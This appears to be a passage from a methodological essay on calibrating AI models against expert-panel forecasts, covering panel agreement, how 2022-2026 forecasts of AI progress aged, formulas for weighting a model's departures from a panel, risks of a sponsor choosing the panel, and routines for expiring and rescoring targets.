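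## When the panel is wrong or out of date

Users have to judge a target for a contested question by indirect signs. The obvious ones are how closely the experts agreed and how many took part, but neither is reliable. A target can also go out of date, as some recent forecasts of AI progress did within a year.

### Agreement and panel size

In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels, each with at least ten experts and ten calibration questions. Together, the panels had 698 experts and 586 quantities with known true values. Cooke measured agreement in two ways: how often the experts' medians fell on the same side of the true value, and how often their 90% ranges all contained it or all missed it.

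Agreement did not predict how well a panel performed. In panels where the experts' medians tended to fall on the same side of the truth, the experts had lower statistical accuracy, but the average of their medians had somewhat smaller errors. The experts whose ranges agreed most with their colleagues' were usually the most accurate in panels that were accurate overall, but usually the least accurate in inaccurate panels. A user can't tell from agreement alone which kind of panel they have, though the calibration questions give some indication.

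The averaged medians of larger panels tended to be further from the true value, although the experts on those panels had better statistical accuracy on average. Both relationships were weak. Cooke notes that the averaged medians in these 40 panels missed by an average of 23,221 times the true value, compared with 1,472 times in an earlier set of 49 panels that included 22 smaller ones. This comparison shows very little about panel size, because a few enormous errors dominate such averages. One averaged forecast was off by about eight orders of magnitude, which could account for the 23,221 by itself. The result also concerns averaged medians, not linear pools.

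A narrow target is therefore not necessarily safe. The experts may have strong evidence, but they may also have read the same papers, or they may all have stated ranges that were too narrow. Cooke found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts, based on where the true values fell in their distributions. At that correlation, by the earlier formula for shared errors, a panel of eleven is equivalent to only about 2.2 independent experts.

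A developer with many panels can check whether narrow pooled distributions have been reliable. Suppose 18 panels each answered ten calibration questions, for 180 in total. The developer takes the 90 questions with the narrowest pooled distributions and counts how many true values fell outside the 90% range. About nine should, so if 20 did, the developer should be most suspicious of the narrowest targets.

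### How forecasts of AI progress aged

Forecasts of AI progress are a useful test because many of the questions have already resolved. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions now have answers. These are the probabilities the participants had given to what AI went on to achieve:

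| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Suppose a developer had used the superforecasters' 2.3% as a calibration target. A model that gave AI an even chance of the gold medal would have been 0.58 nats from that target, and the tester would have marked it as badly wrong. The model's Brier score on the actual outcome would have been 0.25, compared with 0.95 for a model that matched the target.

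In the same tournament, domain experts expected too much of climate technology. Their median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. A correction for experts' underestimates should therefore not assume that they always expect too little.

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts regularly since June 2025. Its 339 members include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and employees of AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics of which only one had been solved. Their median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by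 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

That survey closed on 15 September 2025. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which gives an AI-generated solution to one of the problems, along with a proof that a computer can check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved a second, the Riemann hypothesis. Independent mathematicians confirmed the computer-checked proof the next day, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

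An event with a 10% chance does happen one time in ten, and part of the low figure came from the wording. Some panellists noted that the prize's rules require a two-year wait after publication, which they thought made the early dates almost impossible. But others doubted that AI could do the mathematics at all, either because current models could not do this kind of creative work or because it would take an entirely new AI design. Because LEAP recorded these reasons, an analyst can see which assumption failed and look for other forecasts that depended on it.

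Another LEAP forecast was nearly out of date before the survey closed. The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), this figure was 1.5 hours when a new survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was 84% of the expected rise, with more than seven months of the year left.

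Short-term forecasts of a quantity with a visible trend can be more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results on several benchmarks. The forecast for one very hard set of mathematics problems was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The main failure was a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

The most abrupt recent change came from the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI development. In August 2026, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reported that the group's forecasts had hardly changed and that it was somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously,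 even the one who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their main reason was a METR estimate, from which they calculated that AI was already making progress at one company 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Under their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance. The group isn't a representative panel, and its new forecast could be wrong too, since it relies heavily on an uncertain estimate. But the forecasters themselves abandoned a forecast they had recently felt surer about, so a calibration target based on their August figures would have needed replacing in November.

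### Models that may know more than the panel

A model's answer can be better than a panel's because it draws on later evidence. LEAP's 20% forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 was a reasonable summary of expert opinion in 2025. A current model that gives 99% is 3.2 nats from that target, although its answer is much better. Testers can account for this by comparing the dates of the panel's evidence and the model's.

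It is harder to tell whether a model judges the same evidence better than the experts did. The best data come from forecasting competitions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. If a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and about 15% of the time for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These figures are compatible with parity, but the comparison could also miss a modest human advantage.

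FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions for the benchmark in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, a superforecasting company, objects in *Not So Fast* that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human baseline. The company has an obvious interest, but FRI acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. On questions taken from prediction markets, much of the systems' accuracy may also come from the market prices they see. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark reliably beat the price they had been given.

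In the summer 2026 round of a Metaculus competition, people and AI systems forecast at the same time. Ten professional forecasters scored 0.26 points per question more than a team of the ten best AI systems, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system in 2026.

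If models are now about as good as expert forecasters and still improving, a fixed target could make them worse. Suppose a model's probabilities are typically off by 5 percentage points and a panel's by 10. Training the model to match the panel would double its error. The panel might still deserve some weight, because averaging can cancel errors. If $e_m$ and $e_P$ are the typical errors of the model and the panel, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the panel's best weight is

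$$w_P = \frac{e_m^2 - \rho\, e_m e_P}{e_m^2 + e_P^2 - 2\rho\, e_m e_P}$$

If the panel's errors are unrelated to the model's, the panel's best weight is 20%, and the blend would typically be off by 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the panel's best weight is zero. A correlation that high is plausible because models learn much of what they know from experts' writing.

However, nobody can measure $e_m$ or $e_P$ on a contested question. Good Judgment notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the benchmark's resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest time horizons, so a good record there is weak evidence about the ice sheets in 2100. In FRI's 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on the risks to humanity by 2100, so short-run accuracy did not favour any particular long-run view.

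Both arguments are sound. A developer therefore shouldn't train a strong model toward a panel's answer just because the two differ, and a tester shouldn't assume the model is right just because it does well on other questions.

### A rule for departures

Testers need to decide how to treat a model that departs from the target. They could accept a departure only if the model gives reasons and has a track record on similar questions that have been resolved, though nobody appears to have tested this rule.

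A model that disagrees with the panel should give reasons a specialist can check, such as a measurement the panel didn't have or an error in a calculation the panel relied on. "The evidence is uncertain" wouldn't qualify. If the model cites a document, the tester can ask again without it in a fresh conversation. If the model's probability stays the same, the document probably wasn't why it disagreed.

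The record should show whether the model's past departures from expert forecasts improved on them. For each resolved question $i$, let $P_i$ be the experts' pooled probability, $q_i$ the model's probability and $a_i$ the outcome. The tester calculates

$$w = \frac{\sum_i (q_i-P_i)(a_i-P_i)}{\sum_i (q_i-P_i)^2}$$

The weight $w$ is the share of each departure that the tester should have accepted to get the best Brier score. A $w$ of 0 means the departures contained no useful information, and a $w$ of 1 means the tester should have accepted them in full. Suppose $w$ is 0.4, the target for a new question is 36.5%, and the model gives 60% with good reasons. The tester then moves the target four-tenths of the way toward the model's answer, to about 46%, and reports how far that answer is from both the original and the adjusted target.

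The record has to include every question that both the model and the experts forecast, and the forecasts must predate the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* collects earlier claims that models beat top forecasters. Its reviewers distrust these claims because the tests used events that had already happened, so information about the outcomes could have leaked in.

Estimating $w$ reliably takes many questions. If the model typically departs from the panel by 20 points on events with a chance of around 30%, the standard error of $w$ after 100 questions is about 0.23, so a result of 0.4 could easily be luck. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 would take more than 500 questions. Until then, the tester should use a lower value of $w$ than the record suggests.

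No questions similar to the collapse of Antarctica's ice cliffs have been resolved, so $w$ can't be estimated for it. If the model gives good reasons for disagreeing with the panel, the tester should list its answer as an open disagreement and leave it out of the score. The developer shouldn't train the model to stop disagreeing. If specialists later find that one of those reasons is right, the panel should see it.

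### Who controls the target

Whoever picks the experts can change the target considerably even if every expert answers honestly. Replacing two of the six glaciologists who answered 95% with two who would answer 10% would lower the pooled estimate from 61% to 44%.

A panel balanced by profession can still consist mostly of people who lean one way. In LEAP's surveys, Murphy and colleagues found that computer scientists, economists, industry employees and policy researchers rarely differed significantly as groups. Yet disagreement between individuals accounted for 51% of the variation in the forecasts.

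A company with a stake in the result could also word the question favourably, or choose background reading or calibration questions that suit one camp. It could even convene several panels and publish only the result it likes. If panels differ by chance as much as the two malware panels did, and the differences follow a bell curve, the highest of three results will on average be about 12 points above a typical panel's.

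An AI company would probably gain from a target with low probabilities on questions about the dangers of AI, because a model that gave reassuring answers would then appear well calibrated. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. An AI company could pay for a panel, but a separate body should choose the members, for example by publishing a list of eligible experts and drawing names by lot within each camp. That body should also register every panel publicly before the first estimates come in, so that no one can hide an unwelcome result.

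Publication lets outsiders catch errors as well as manipulation. When FRI announced LEAP, one of the main findings it reported was a 23% chance of rapid AI progress. Readers in the online discussion *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the announcement misdescribed this figure, and FRI corrected it. The readers could spot the error only because they could compare the announcement with the question the experts had answered.

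A record of dissent should include each minority view, the reasons for it and the number of experts who held it. It should also include who withdrew and why, and whether the members accept the published summary as a fair account of their views. If the minority later turns out to be right, readers can use the record to check whether the organizers properly considered its evidence.

### A maintenance routine

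Developers should decide how to maintain a target before publishing it, because they will be tempted to keep an old target that favours their own model.

A target's expiry date should depend on how fast the evidence changes. Three to six months seems right for many questions about AI, while a target for the ice sheets might last five years or until the next major IPCC assessment. The developer can check whether the interval is too long by repeating a few questions. LEAP asked experts twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040. The share who thought the most likely outcome was a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. If the answers change by more than the normal difference between two panels, the developer should shorten the interval.

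**Triggers for a new elicitation.** Some events should end a target's use early. Sarma and colleagues want triggers tied to observable events, such as AI systems independently completing multi-week software projects. When a panel meets, each camp should name a result that would change its mind. For the ice cliffs, this might be a particular pattern of retreat after a floating ice shelf breaks up.

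The developer can also ask the panel for 90% ranges on, say, 40 quantities that will become known within two years. If the ranges are sound, about four of the quantities should fall outside them. If the quantities are also independent, eight or more would fall outside only about 4% of the time, so eight misses is a reasonable trigger. A single miss isn't, because some are expected even when the ranges are sound.

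**Scoring old targets.** When a question resolves, the developer should score the target as a forecast and publish the result, even if the target scored badly. Simple rules make a good comparison. In FRI's 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts did much better than individual forecasters, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule.

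The developer should also score the models it tested against the outcomes. If the models closest to the target score best, the target was useful. If the developer penalized models that did better than these, it should reconsider the other targets from the same panel.

The developer should withdraw a target when it expires without a replacement, when someone finds a serious fault in its wording or the panel's membership, or when evidence refutes an assumption that most of the panel relied on. The developer should keep the old version online, marked as withdrawn with the reason given, and remove it from any training data. It should then name the models trained on the target and test them again. Until a new panel has met, testers should report that the question has no current target and leave it out of the models' scores.
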